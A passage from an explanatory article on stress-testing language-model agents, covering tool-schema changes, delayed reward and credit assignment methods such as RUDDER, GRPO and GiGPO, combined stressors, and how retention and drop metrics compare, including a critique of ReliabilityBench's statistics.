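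The smaller model was more fragile. After GRPO training with the basic harness, its score fell from 56.0% to 19.7% when only the tool names changed. After training with the rich harness, it fell by 4.1 points.

### Calls to tools that do not exist

Kim and colleagues found that under v2.0, 81.2% of calls by the 7B agents trained with GiGPO were invalid with the basic harness and 75.1% with the middle one. At 81.2%, a run of 50 steps would contain only about nine valid calls. Even the simplest chores have three or four stages, and finding an object can take several calls by itself.

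With the rich harness, 95.7% of the agent's calls were well-formed, but about 35% of those were for actions that were impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a place where the agent wasn't standing. These calls made up most of the agent's remaining trouble.

In their invalid calls to move to a countertop, the agents wrote GoTo("countertop 1") or navigate_to("countertop 1"). Neither is valid in any of the three schemas, so the agents hadn't simply memorized the old call. They seem to have learned that tool names are verbs, which is true in v1.0 and nearly always in v1.1 but false for most tools in v2.0. That would explain why new names did little harm to the 7B model but a new structure did a lot.

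Ignoring the tool list was another shortcut that training didn't correct, because the list was the same in every run. A rich description may discourage the shortcut by giving the agent facts that help it choose its next step, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

It also doesn't separate the effect of training with a rich harness from the effect of having one during the test. Kim and colleagues tried adding the rich harness after training, but only with the old tools. The 7B agent trained by GRPO with the basic harness scored 55.4% that way, no better than before, while the agent that had the rich harness all along scored 77.9%. These results don't show whether better descriptions would help an agent recover after its tools change, which a developer would need to know when updating them.

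### The same test in an online store

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment in WebShop, the simulated online store, with the 3B model and 500 shopping requests. This time the new schema split a tool instead of merging several. The agent had trained with one tool for searching and another for clicking on anything. The new schema replaced the click tool with five tools, including one just for choosing a product option such as a colour.

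The richer harness differed from the basic one by a single line, which listed the options the agent had selected so far.

| GiGPO agent | Success, old tools | Success, new tools | Steps, old tools | Steps, new tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic harness | 54.7% | 33.5% | 5.0 | 10.6 |
| Richer harness | 65.3% | 61.9% | 5.4 | 7.4 |

The richer harness cut the loss from 21.2 points to 3.4. Its advantage was smaller with GRPO, where the two agents scored 43.4% and 48.7% on the new tools.

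This makes the overall finding more credible but its explanation less certain. Both harnesses described the tools in the same words and listed the actions available on the page, so the advantage can't have come from better tool descriptions, although it might have in ALFWorld. Perhaps an agent that doesn't have to keep track of its selections has more capacity left for an unfamiliar format.

After the update, both agents also needed more steps per purchase, which the success rate does not measure. The more robust agent needed two more steps, and the other needed twice as many as before. If each step costs money, the update makes even successful purchases more expensive.

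The study covers two simulated environments and two small models that are now old. Kim and colleagues restrict their conclusions to small and medium-sized models trained for a specific workflow. Companies use such models because they are cheap to run. The paper mentions the three seeds when describing the tests, so the averages may not show how much results would vary between training runs. The middle and rich harnesses also depend on the simulator for information about which tools will work at each moment, which a real booking system may not provide.

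The agents at least had an accurate description of the new tools. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, ToolQA-D, in which the tools' names and behaviour drift without the agent knowing. An agent that fails even with an accurate description would probably do no better without one.

### Does more change always do more harm?

In RobustRLlib, more severe disturbances do more harm on average. Individual cases break this pattern often enough that testers cannot safely assume, as they commonly do, that an agent that passes the strongest level will also pass the milder ones.

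Noise sometimes helped agents in the simple grid games mentioned earlier. This can happen when a policy gets stuck. An agent that walks into a wall, sees the same view and makes the same choice will stay there until the run ends, unless a random step to the side frees it. A little noise could therefore raise the success rate, but a lot would stop the agent from reaching its goal.

The tool schemas are a different kind of exception. Kim and colleagues call v2.0, which merges tools, the stronger change because it departs further from v1.0. But for the untrained 7B model with the rich harness, merging tools raised the score from 29.0% to 35.8%, while the milder change, renaming them, lowered it slightly, to 26.3%. Distance from v1.0 matters only for an agent trained on v1.0.

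A suite should therefore include intermediate levels and report each of them separately.

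## Reward that arrives late

Delayed reward is reward that arrives some steps after the action that earned it. With a fixed delay of d steps,

reward received at step t = reward earned at step t − d

In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested simulated robots by delaying each reward for a set number of steps. Real delays often vary, as when an airline issues one ticket in seconds and the next after a day. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) describes a formal version of this problem, in which every action has its own delay and the learner doesn't know it in advance.

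Several other conditions are easy to confuse with delayed reward.

| Condition | What it means | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed reward | Reward comes some steps after the action that earned it | Credit for choosing the right flight comes when the airline issues the ticket |
| Sparse reward | Most steps earn nothing | Only a finished booking earns a reward |
| Delayed observation | The agent sees an old state | Search shows the fares from two steps ago |
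| Delayed action | The environment carries out an action late | The airline processes a hold two steps after the request |
| Discounting | The learner counts later reward for less | The lower γ is, the less a booking many steps away counts |

Reward can be delayed without being sparse, as when a walking robot earns reward at every step but receives each one ten steps late. A single reward at the end of a run is sparse, and it is also delayed for every action except the last. Most language-model agents train with this kind of reward, so papers about them often use "sparse" and "delayed" together.

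Delayed observations and actions can hurt an agent's performance after training has ended, because the agent acts on old information or its actions take effect too late. The "latency" tests that Chen and colleagues include in RobustRLlib use delays of this kind and do not change when the reward arrives.

### Why a finished policy acts the same

If a policy has stopped learning and bases its actions on a history that contains no rewards, the timing of the reward can't affect what the agent does. The flight agent will make the same calls and bookings whether its reward comes immediately, next week or never.

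Delaying reward therefore tests the training procedure. The tester trains some copies of the agent with immediate reward and others with late reward, then scores them all under the same conditions. This takes far more computation than rerunning a finished agent with a broken tool. It also requires several copies of each kind, because two training runs with the same setup can differ by chance.

The exceptions are agents that keep learning or that read their rewards as they work. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) describes an algorithm that adds each past action and its reward to the prompt, so that a language model can choose better without retraining. If those rewards came one step late, the prompt would pair each one with the wrong action.

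An agent that keeps learning can be designed to wait for the outcome of a run before judging what it has learned. The system in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) stores rules it has inferred from experience and often can't judge them until the run ends. A successful run counts in a rule's favour, but a failed run counts against it only if the agent also got stuck in a loop, because otherwise the failure may have had another cause. The system judges each rule at most once per run, however often the agent used it.

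### When the log loses reward

Delay can lower a score without changing what the agent does. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 at each of 100 steps, and every reward arrives ten steps late. Only 90 rewards have arrived by the end of the run. If the return counts only those, it is 90 instead of 100, and retention is 0.9 even though the robot moved exactly as before.

The flight agent's only reward comes at the last step, so a one-step delay would push it past the end of the run and give every agent a score of zero. Training would fail too, because the learner would never receive a reward. The tester can avoid both problems by recording each reward when the agent earns it and delivering late rewards to the learner after the run ends.

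### How delay misleads a learner

A late reward arrives just after an action that didn't earn it. If an agent takes actions A, B and C, and only A earns a reward, a two-step delay means the reward arrives just after C. A learner that credits the latest action will then repeat C.

Learners that look further ahead make a milder version of this mistake. They credit an action with the discounted sum of all the rewards that follow it, but when rewards arrive d steps late, the first d of those rewards belong to earlier actions. For a robot that earns a steady reward over a very long run, with γ = 0.99 and d = 100, about 63% of the return that follows an action comes from what the robot did before it. The rest is the action's own return, multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

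A constant delay shrinks the return each action produces by the same factor, so the best action remains the best, though the learner needs more data to find it. The ranking of actions can change when only some rewards are delayed. If one action gives a reward of 0.5 immediately and another gives a reward of 1 after 100 steps, a learner with γ = 0.99 values the second at 0.37 and picks the first.

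Delay also breaks an assumption behind most of the standard methods, the Markov property, which here means that the current state and action determine how likely each reward is. With a delay, the reward that arrives now depends on the state and action of d steps ago. The classic repair is to make the recent past part of the state. Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, set it out for a system whose observations and rewards both arrive d steps late:

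extended state = (latest state seen, last d actions)

This restores the Markov property, but the number of states grows exponentially with the delay. With four actions and d = 5, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences of recent actions, so a grid with 100 squares has 102,400 extended states. Lee and colleagues reduce this number by merging extended states that imply the same present state. For example, away from the walls, a robot that moves up and then left reaches the same square as one that moves left and then up, so the learner can treat the two histories alike. If actions have no random effects, merging leaves no more states than there were without the delay.

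When only the reward is late, and the delay is fixed and known, a much simpler fix is to record the run and move every reward back by the length of the delay before training on it. A suite that delays all rewards by exactly ten steps may therefore test little more than whether the developer made this correction. Delays that vary, or that merge several rewards into one total, are harder to undo. The coding agents in *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* face merged rewards, since the learner sees only the total reward for a task and not what each decision contributed.

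### Simulated robots with late reward

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained two algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, on four simulated tasks: swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body. The delays were present throughout training and ranged from 0 to 20 steps for actions and observations and from 0 to 100 steps for reward. The score was the average return over the last 100 of 30,000 training episodes, and they repeated the training with five random seeds.

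Late reward did the least harm. On most of the tasks, scores didn't fall significantly until the delay reached 100 steps, but the humanoid's scores fell quickly with long delays. When Dulac-Arnold and colleagues later combined several stressors, their easiest setting delayed actions and observations by 3 steps and reward by 10.

These results suggest that the algorithms could still trace a late reward to the action that earned it, and that this is harder for a humanoid. The kind of reward probably also helped. A robot that is walking steadily earns nearly the same reward at every step, so the reward from ten steps ago is a good substitute for the current one. The flight agent has no such substitute, because its reward comes once and depends on particular choices. The results are therefore weak evidence that language-model agents would also tolerate long delays.

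The logging error described above could also explain part of the drop at a 100-step delay. Runs in this family of tasks last 1,000 steps, so if the log left out reward that had not arrived when the run ended, even a perfect robot would lose a tenth of its score.

### Moving the reward to where the agent earned it

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) analysed why long delays are such a problem for two standard ways of estimating an action's value.

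Temporal-difference methods adjust the estimate of future reward at each step towards the estimate at the next step. In the simplest version, a reward at the end of the first run changes only the estimate for the last step. Each later run extends the change back one more step, so with a 20-step delay, the reward takes 20 runs to affect the estimate for the first action. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that the number of updates needed to correct such an estimate grows exponentially with the delay.

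Monte Carlo methods wait until the run is over and then update their estimates using the return the agent actually got. A late reward therefore affects the first action's estimate as soon as the run ends, but the return also includes the effects of everything that happened after that action, which adds noise. The number of estimates affected by this noise can grow exponentially with the delay.

RUDDER gives reward earlier by training a neural network to predict the final return at every step of a run. Each step's reward is the change in that prediction. Suppose the network predicts a 50% chance that the flight agent will succeed at the start, 60% after a good search, 90% after the agent holds the cheapest seat and 100% after it confirms. The three actions receive rewards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, and the remaining 0.5, from the initial prediction, is a fixed amount assigned at the start. If the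 agent had held the wrong flight, the prediction would have fallen and that action would have received a negative reward immediately.

In each run, the redistributed rewards add up to the original one, with a correction at the end if the prediction was off. The best policy therefore stays the same even when the predictions are poor. Poor predictions can still slow learning by rewarding the wrong steps.

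In one artificial test of RUDDER, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two matter. Going up and then right loses 50 points immediately but earns 150 at the end, while any other start earns 50 points immediately and nothing later. As the delay grew, RUDDER learned the better start exponentially faster than the comparison methods.

The results on 52 Atari games were more modest. Adding RUDDER to PPO made learning faster in 32 games and raised final scores in 29, just over half. The gains were large in four games, including Bowling, that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected for their long delays. They warn that the method may not help when rewards arrive quickly, because the prediction network takes time to train.

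*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) lists several successors. The simplest, IRCR, drops the prediction network and gives every step an equal share of the return.

### One score for every step

GRPO, the algorithm behind many language-model agents, also treats all the steps of a run alike. Their credit depends on how the run scored against others of the same task:

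credit for every step of run i = (reward of run i − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Four runs of the flight task received rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5.

| Run | What the agent did | Reward | Credit for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched the wrong date, searched the right date, held the cheapest flight, confirmed | 1 | +1 |
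| 2 | Searched the right date, held the cheapest flight, let the hold expire | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Searched the right date, held a dearer flight, confirmed | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Searched the right date, held the cheapest flight, confirmed | 1 | +1 |

The mistake in run 1 gets the same credit as the steps that rescued the booking. Searching the wrong date first received a credit of +1, while searching the right date first received −1, −1 and +1 across three runs. This group of runs therefore teaches the agent to start with the wrong date.

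The error shrinks over many groups. Searching the wrong date doesn't make success more likely, so it will turn up in failed runs about as often as in successful ones, or more often. GRPO's credit is noisy, so the agent needs more runs to learn the same thing. If all four runs had failed, every credit would have been zero and the agent would have learned nothing from the group.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on household chores in ALFWorld and counted how often the same action in the same state got positive credit in one run and negative credit in another. At its peak during training, this noise affected more than 40% of the actions they could compare. Some disagreement is unavoidable because a good action can precede a failure, but at this level most of the signal cancels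 out.

They also report that over 73% of runs failed and so gave no learning signal. This overstates the loss, because GRPO learns from a failed run whenever another run in its group succeeds, as the table shows. However, GRPO can't distinguish a near miss from a run that made no progress, and 39% to 47% of the runs completed at least one stage of the chore before failing.

### Comparing actions from the same state

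GiGPO keeps GRPO's score for the whole run and adds a second one for each step. It looks for states that occur more than once in a group of runs, collects the actions the agent took there, and compares the discounted returns that followed:

credit for a step = credit for the run + ω × (discounted return from that step − average from the same state)

Feng and colleagues set ω to 1. They also tried dividing the second term by its standard deviation, as GRPO does, with mixed results. In their example, an agent is on a page of search results in an online shop. In one run, it clicks the second item, which is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and buys it. In another, it clicks "next page" from the same results and never finds the product. If the purchase comes right after the correct click and γ is 0.9, the returns are 0.9 for the first item, 0.73 for the second and 0 for the next page. GiGPO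 therefore ranks the correct click above the wrong one, which was two steps further from the reward, while GRPO would credit both equally.

The wrong click still gets more credit than the average action in that state, and loses this advantage only when most runs go straight to the first item. GiGPO would also favor the wrong date in the flight example. All four runs begin in the same state, and with γ = 0.9 the wrong date has a return of 0.73, while the right date averages 0.27 because two of its three runs later failed. The step score removes some of the noise from what happened before an action, but later events still affect it.

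Using the discount to rank actions is also less reliable when delays vary for reasons the agent doesn't control. If the airline took 2 steps to issue one ticket and 12 to issue another, the same good choice would score 0.81 in the first case and 0.28 in the second.

Feng and colleagues trained both algorithms with eight runs per group and averaged the results over three seeds. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO raised the success rate from 72.8% to 86.1% in ALFWorld and from 56.8% to 67.4% in WebShop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 12.6 and 9.1 points. The extra calculation took about half a second of a six-minute training step.

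GiGPO depends on states repeating. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the step groups contained at least two actions. A real booking system constantly changes fares and issues new reference numbers, so exact matches would be rare. Without any matches, GiGPO is the same as GRPO. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) refines the comparison by giving more weight to steps that agents reached in similar ways.

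Wang and colleagues instead give credit for milestones, such as picking up the right object. An action earns more credit the closer it comes to the next milestone, and the method compares it only with actions from runs that reached the same milestone. In the flight example, a correct search in run 2 would keep its credit even though the hold later expired. With the smaller model, the method raised success in ALFWorld to 91.4%. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated experiments, it reached 45.3%, compared with 25.8% for GiGPO and 21.1% for GRPO. The improvement comes partly from the extra information someone supplies by deciding which events count as milestones and writing a program to detect them.

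### Does a longer wait do more harm?

The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) says that a single final reward becomes a noisier signal for each step as runs get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), also a survey, qualifies this by noting that the noise doesn't depend on length alone. The experiments mostly fit the first survey's claim, but they compare different tasks rather than different delays.

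In tests by Wang and colleagues, the smaller model trained with GRPO succeeded on 76.7% of short chores, 73.9% of medium ones and 53.5% of long ones. The long group appears to contain only one kind of chore, putting two objects away, because every score listed for the earlier methods matches the score Feng and colleagues report for that chore. The lower success rate on long chores may therefore come from something particular to handling two objects rather than from the longer wait for reward.

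*How Much, Then Where* (2026) compares two ways of dividing credit in ALFWorld. The finer method was ahead by 0.4 points in runs of up to 5 actions, by 1.4 and 3.4 points in the next two groups, and by 5.6 points in runs of 21 or more. This fits the idea that precise credit is more valuable when waits are long. However, the result comes from one random seed, and run length depends partly on how well the agent is doing, because a lost agent takes more steps.

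None of these studies kept a language-model agent's task the same and changed only how late the reward came, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues did for robots. There is little direct evidence on how delayed reward affects such agents.

### Consequences that take weeks

For language models that have already been trained, the closest thing to a test of delayed reward is a test of delayed consequences. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, put 16 recent models in charge of buying fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler for 90 days. The models didn't learn between runs, but they could read the company's records and keep notes, so the timing of feedback could affect what they did.

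In some versions, a restaurant that received less than it ordered gradually cut its future orders. Three weeks of deliveries that were 10% short led it to cut them by two-thirds. The agent could prevent this by buying emergency supplies to cover any shortfall.

Only three of the models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 per quarter. GPT-6 Astra did best of the models, at $7,749, while a scripted expert made $10,795. Bansal and colleagues examined 323 quarters, run by nine of the models, in which customers reacted to shortfalls. In 69 of them (21%), the agent wrote down that its own short deliveries were driving customers away. It also extended protection to all six customers within three days of that note in only 12 of the 323 quarters (4%). Grok 4.7 wrote such a note in 26 quarters but never extended protection to all six customers within the three days.

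The 4% figure understates the agents' performance, because some had protected their customers before there was anything to diagnose. By day 14, Gemini 4 Argon had protected all of its customers' orders and GPT-6 Astra had protected 93.5%. To see whether agents were responding to the losses, the researchers ran the same businesses with customers who never cut their orders. From day 14 on, protection rose on average only 1.5 percentage points more when customers could cut their orders than when they could not, and no single model showed a clear difference.

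This comparison tests whether agents respond to a late penalty, but it doesn't measure how much the lateness matters, because the other version has no penalty. A test of delay would compare customers who cut their orders the next morning with customers who cut them by the same amount three weeks later. The agents also often failed to act on their own forecasts of demand. In 107 of the 136 cases where they had written one down, they stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount.

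Bansal and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, with a shorter wait for reward. They restored a recorded run to a morning between day 60 and day 85 and let the model finish the quarter four times from there. A continuation earned 1 if it made more profit than the recorded run and 0 otherwise. Everything before the restored morning was identical, so it couldn't affect the comparison. Each decision was at most 30 days from its reward instead of 90.

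On a business the model hadn't seen, the average loss fell from $5,984 to $4,495 per quarter after training. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be chance. The change in behaviour was clearer. The agent withdrew its protection from customers 5.8 times per quarter before training and 1.0 times after. Since the comparison is with the untrained model, not one trained on whole quarters, it doesn't show how much the shorter wait for reward contributed.

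## Putting the stressors together in one suite

A tester can build a stress suite for the flight agent in six steps:

1. Write tasks whose end state a program can check, such as a confirmed reservation on the cheapest flight in Ana Ruiz's name.
2. Run every task clean, using the harness and grader that the stressed runs will use.
3. Write a stressed version of each task for each stressor, and check that the goal is unchanged and still achievable.
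4. Choose severity levels that users are likely to meet, such as one failed call and three failed calls.
5. Run each version several times.
6. Test the stressors one at a time, then together.

The third step takes the most work. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) used language models for it. One model removed, added or falsified information in a single place: the user's request, the written procedure, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions. A second model then checked that only that place had changed, that the goal was the same and still achievable, and that the task still ran. If any check failed, the first model tried again.

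Deleting a detail can make a task impossible, so in those versions a simulated user supplies the detail if the agent asks. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add, and the deleted detail was the buyer's own valuation multiple. The agent could have asked for it or found it in a slide deck. It did neither, and answered $2,097 million instead of $5,871.6 million.

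The researchers tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, with 12 stressed versions of every task. They ran each clean task only once per model, which is too few because all 12 comparisons use the same clean score. On a benchmark that marks each task right or wrong, a lucky clean run on one of the 25 tasks makes all 12 measured drops in score four points too large. A common rule for comparing one control with m other conditions is to run the control about √m times as often as each of the others, which is about 3.5 times here.

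A suite also needs updating. *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends turning every failure in real use into a permanent test. It warns that testers most often miss changes in a business process, such as a late approval, because every tool still responds normally.

### Sixteen cells

The tester can switch rewording, tool outages and changed dynamics on or off when the test starts, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Delayed reward needs its own training arm. Agents trained with immediate reward and agents trained with delayed reward both take all eight tests, which makes 16 cells. Running 100 tasks five times each in every cell takes 8,000 runs.

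The five runs should come from five separately trained copies of the agent, since training runs vary. This adds no test runs, but the developer has to train ten agents. If the agent keeps learning while it works, the tester can delay its reward during the test. Each cell then needs a fresh copy, since earlier runs would otherwise change the agent.

Adding severity levels multiplies the number of runs. Three levels for each of the three switches, plus "off", give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, or 128 cells and 64,000 runs. The suite needs far fewer runs if it combines the stressors at one level only and tests the other two levels one stressor at a time. This adds six cells per arm, for a total of 28 cells and 14,000 runs.

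### Do the stressors make each other worse?

Suppose the agent trained with immediate reward scores 0.90 clean, 0.85 with reworded requests, 0.70 with outages and 0.60 with changed dynamics. Its retentions are 0.94, 0.78 and 0.67. If each stressor removes its share of successes independently of the others, the score under all three is the clean score times the three retentions:

0.90 × (0.85/0.90) × (0.70/0.90) × (0.60/0.90) = 0.44

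The next table compares this prediction with invented measurements.

| Stressors | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording and outage | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Rewording and changed dynamics | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Outage and changed dynamics | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| All three | 0.44 | 0.30 |

The measured 0.30 suggests that the stressors make each other worse. Outages and changed dynamics are the only pair whose result fell below its prediction. Multiplying that pair's 0.33 by the retention for rewording gives 0.31, close to the measured 0.30, so rewording adds only its usual effect. The pair probably falls short because a rejected call could now mean either a busy tool or a new format, and the agent can't tell whether to wait or to rewrite the call.

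The prediction assumes that the stressors cause failures independently. If all the runs that fail under the milder stressors also fail under changed dynamics, the combined score would be 0.60. If no run fails under more than one stressor, the losses add up, and the score would be 0.90 − 0.05 − 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.35. A measured 0.38 would be ambiguous because it lies within this range. A score of 0.30 is below the range, so some runs must fail only when stressors combine, provided the gap is larger than the noise and no stressor makes a run succeed that would otherwise fail.

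Tasks of unequal difficulty also distort the prediction. Suppose each of two stressors leaves half the tasks at 100% success and reduces the other half to 20%. Each stressor alone gives an average of 60%, which predicts 36% for the two together. But the easy half stays at 100% and the hard half falls to 4%, so the true average is 52%. The tester should multiply the retention rates task by task and then average, although five runs per task give only a very rough estimate of each task's retention.

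*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under single and combined stressors. The agents had 28 tools with meaningless names and had to work out by trial what each did. In one condition, a quarter of the names moved to different tools between tasks. In another, 15% of valid calls timed out, and in a third, the agent had to finish certain tasks within ten actions of a trigger. An episode counted as a success only if the agent solved all five of its tasks. The table gives success rates over 20 episodes, alongside the rates predicted by multiplying the retentions.

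| Model | No stressor | Names move | Timeouts | Action limit | All three, predicted | All three, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 90% | 100% | 80% | 72% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 90% | 85% | 65% | 50% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 70% | 0% |

If the losses from the individual stressors simply added up, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 would each succeed in 70% of episodes, so their actual scores are strong evidence that the stressors interact. Gemini 3.5 Flash would succeed in 40%, or eight episodes out of 20. It succeeded in five, and that difference could be due to chance.

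Moving the names probably makes the action limit harder to meet. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 81 actions for a successful episode without stressors and 152 when names moved, and an agent searching for a moved tool can easily use up ten actions. Toh and colleagues point out that an agent facing both timeouts and moved names can't easily tell which one caused a failure. They didn't test the stressors in pairs, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. The strict scoring makes the collapse look more complete than it was, since Claude Sonnet 5 still solved 2.85 of the five tasks on average.

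Most of the headline drop in success rate, from 93% to 3% across 15 models, came from replacing readable tool names with meaningless ones. That change alone reduced the rate to 32%, and adding the three stressors together reduced it to 3%.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested ten pairs and ten triples of changes on five robot policies. It reports the score under the combined changes minus the score under the most harmful single change, and warns that a negative difference doesn't prove that the changes interact. In the worked example, this difference would be 0.44 − 0.60 = −0.16 even if the stressors were independent.

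Success rates fell much further under some pairs of changes. Cosmos Policy succeeded in 87.5% of runs under one change to the set-up and 99.2% with a differently coloured object, but in only 12.9% with both. The other four policies scored between 9.2% and 12.5% on the same pair. The test has eight tasks, so a policy that always completes one and never completes the others would score 12.5%. Since all five policies scored close to that, the combination may have made seven of the tasks impossible. The benchmark's human review appears to have covered only single changes, because the 1,648 versions it checked match 40 tasks with one of 42 changes each, minus the invalid ones. A tester should check that the goal is still achievable after combining stressors, even if each one passed that check alone.

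### Drop, retention and the worst cell

Drop and retention can rank the same two agents differently.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Score under stress | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Drop | 19 points | 6 points |
| Retention | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Failures per 100 runs | 5, rising to 24 | 70, rising to 76 |

Retention is the same for both agents because each loses a fifth of its successes. But A's users see nearly five times as many failures as before, while B's users would hardly notice the change. The drop in success rate reflects this difference, but it makes weak agents look more robust than they are, since B could never lose more than 30 points. For this reason, Xu, Han and colleagues compare models by relative loss, which is 1 minus retention.

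Which of their two benchmarks shows the larger decline depends on the measure. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a set of banking, consulting and legal tasks, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, which has long tasks in ordinary software. APEX-Agents has the larger drop (15.3 points against 6.6), but Toolathlon has the lower retention (0.74 against 0.78). The drops aren't directly comparable anyway, because only APEX-Agents gives partial credit.

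Retention alone is also a poor guide to which model to use. Kimi-K3 had the best retention on APEX-Agents, 0.975, because its score fell from 40.0 to 39.0. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower retention, 0.94, but scored 80.6 under stress. Retention is unstable when the clean score is low. Hunyuan-3-High fell from 16.0 to 8.3 on Toolathlon, a retention of 0.52. One more clean success in 25 tasks would have lowered its retention to 0.42.

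The worst cell is the lowest score in the suite, 0.30 in the worked example. It is useful to someone who needs the agent to work even when everything goes wrong at once, but it doesn't reflect how rarely that happens. It also depends on what the suite contains. If the tester had run only single stressors, the worst cell would have been 0.60.

Averaging over the stressed cells hides the differences between them. *StressWeb* (2026) tested web agents on the same tasks without stressors and under each of six stressors separately. Average success was 54.3% without stressors, between 43.0% and 49.8% under four of the stressors, and 31.3% and 26.2% under the two that changed how the page responded to actions. The average across the six stressors is 40.4%, which is lower than the results for the first four and well above those for the other two. A suite's results should include the score for every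 cell, so that readers can calculate the measure they need.

### What ReliabilityBench measured

ReliabilityBench is the best-known attempt to put rewording, tool faults and repeated runs into one measure. Gupta calls it a reliability surface:

R(k, ε, λ) = average over tasks of pass^k, with requests reworded at level ε and faults injected at level λ

For example, R(2, 0.1, 0.2) is the chance that the agent succeeds twice in a row on a lightly reworded task with a medium level of faults. Light rewording (ε = 0.1) uses synonyms, other date formats and a different order of conditions. Medium rewording (ε = 0.2) adds paraphrases, irrelevant remarks and corrections partway through.

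| λ | Calls with a fault | Kinds of fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5% | Timeouts, slow responses, empty results |
| 0.2 | 17.5% | Timeouts, temporary rate limits, partial responses, changed formats, stale data |
| 0.3 | 27.5% | Timeouts, dropped connections, account suspensions, partial responses, changed formats, failures that spread |

Raising λ changes the kinds of faults as well as their number, and the two upper levels mix outages with changed interfaces. If a score drops when λ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the tester can't tell whether the number of faults or their kind caused the drop.

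Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran as a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and as a Reflexion agent, which also criticizes its own failures. Each agent ran every task twice at each combination of three rewording levels and two fault levels (0 and 0.2), for a total of 480 runs per model. Another 320 runs tested different kinds of fault separately.

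Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with medium rewording, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. With rewording and faults combined, Gemini's reported score was 84.0%.

The 96.9% equals 155 successes in 160 runs, and each wording level has 160 runs only if runs with and without faults are pooled, so it is not a clean score. The paper also gives 96.88% as the pass^2 without any stressor, which is a different quantity. The 84.0% doesn't fit the design, because neither 80 runs nor 40 pairs of runs can produce it. Because of these problems, readers can't tell from the reported percentages whether rewording and faults make each other worse, which is what the surface was meant to measure.

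Several of the conclusions rest on differences of two or three runs. Gupta reports that rate limits do the most harm, based on 75 successes in 80 runs (93.75%) with rate limits alone and 77 in 80 (96.25%) with mixed faults. The paper's suggestion that a variety of faults may help agents adapt depends on the same two-run difference. ReAct's advantage over Reflexion under medium rewording, 90.0% against 86.3%, is three runs in 80.

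The paper also states that single-run scores overestimate reliability by 20–40%, and that an agent scoring 90% should be expected to achieve 70–80% in use. Its measurements show smaller gaps. The fall from 96.9% to 84.0% means the first score was a 15% overestimate. On the travel tasks, the single-run rate was 87.5% and the pass^2 was 75.0%, a 17% overestimate. Real use could be harsher than the test, but the experiments provide no evidence for a 40% overestimate.

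### More runs or more tasks?

The fall from 96.9% to 88.1% is 14 runs out of 160, but it is less convincing than it would be if the runs were independent. They came from 20 tasks, with eight runs per task at each wording level. If the agent always succeeded at two tasks with the original wording and nearly always failed at them with the new one, those two tasks would account for the whole drop. The result would then show that two rewordings made their tasks harder (or changed them), and it would be little evidence about rewording in general.

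A better analysis compares each task with itself:

dᵢ = clean success rate on task i − stressed success rate on task i

drop = average of dᵢ

standard error = standard deviation of dᵢ / √(number of tasks)

Pairing removes the differences in difficulty between tasks, and treating each task as one data point avoids counting repeated runs as new evidence. Suppose the per-task drops in the worked example's outage cell average 20 points, with a standard deviation of 40. With 100 tasks the standard error is 4 points, so the true drop is probably between 12 and 28. With 400 tasks the standard error would be 2 points. Running the same 100 tasks more times would reduce only the variation that comes from chance within a task.

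Testing for an interaction takes an extra step because the predicted 0.44 is also an estimate. The tester can draw 100 tasks at random from the suite, allowing repeats, and recalculate both the prediction and the measured score using every run of each task drawn. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the difference between the two varies. Xu, Han and colleagues resampled their 25 tasks 2,000 times in this way to test whether different stressors hurt the same tasks. They found some overlap, which was greatest when the stressors changed the same source of information.

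### Choosing the worst condition after seeing the results

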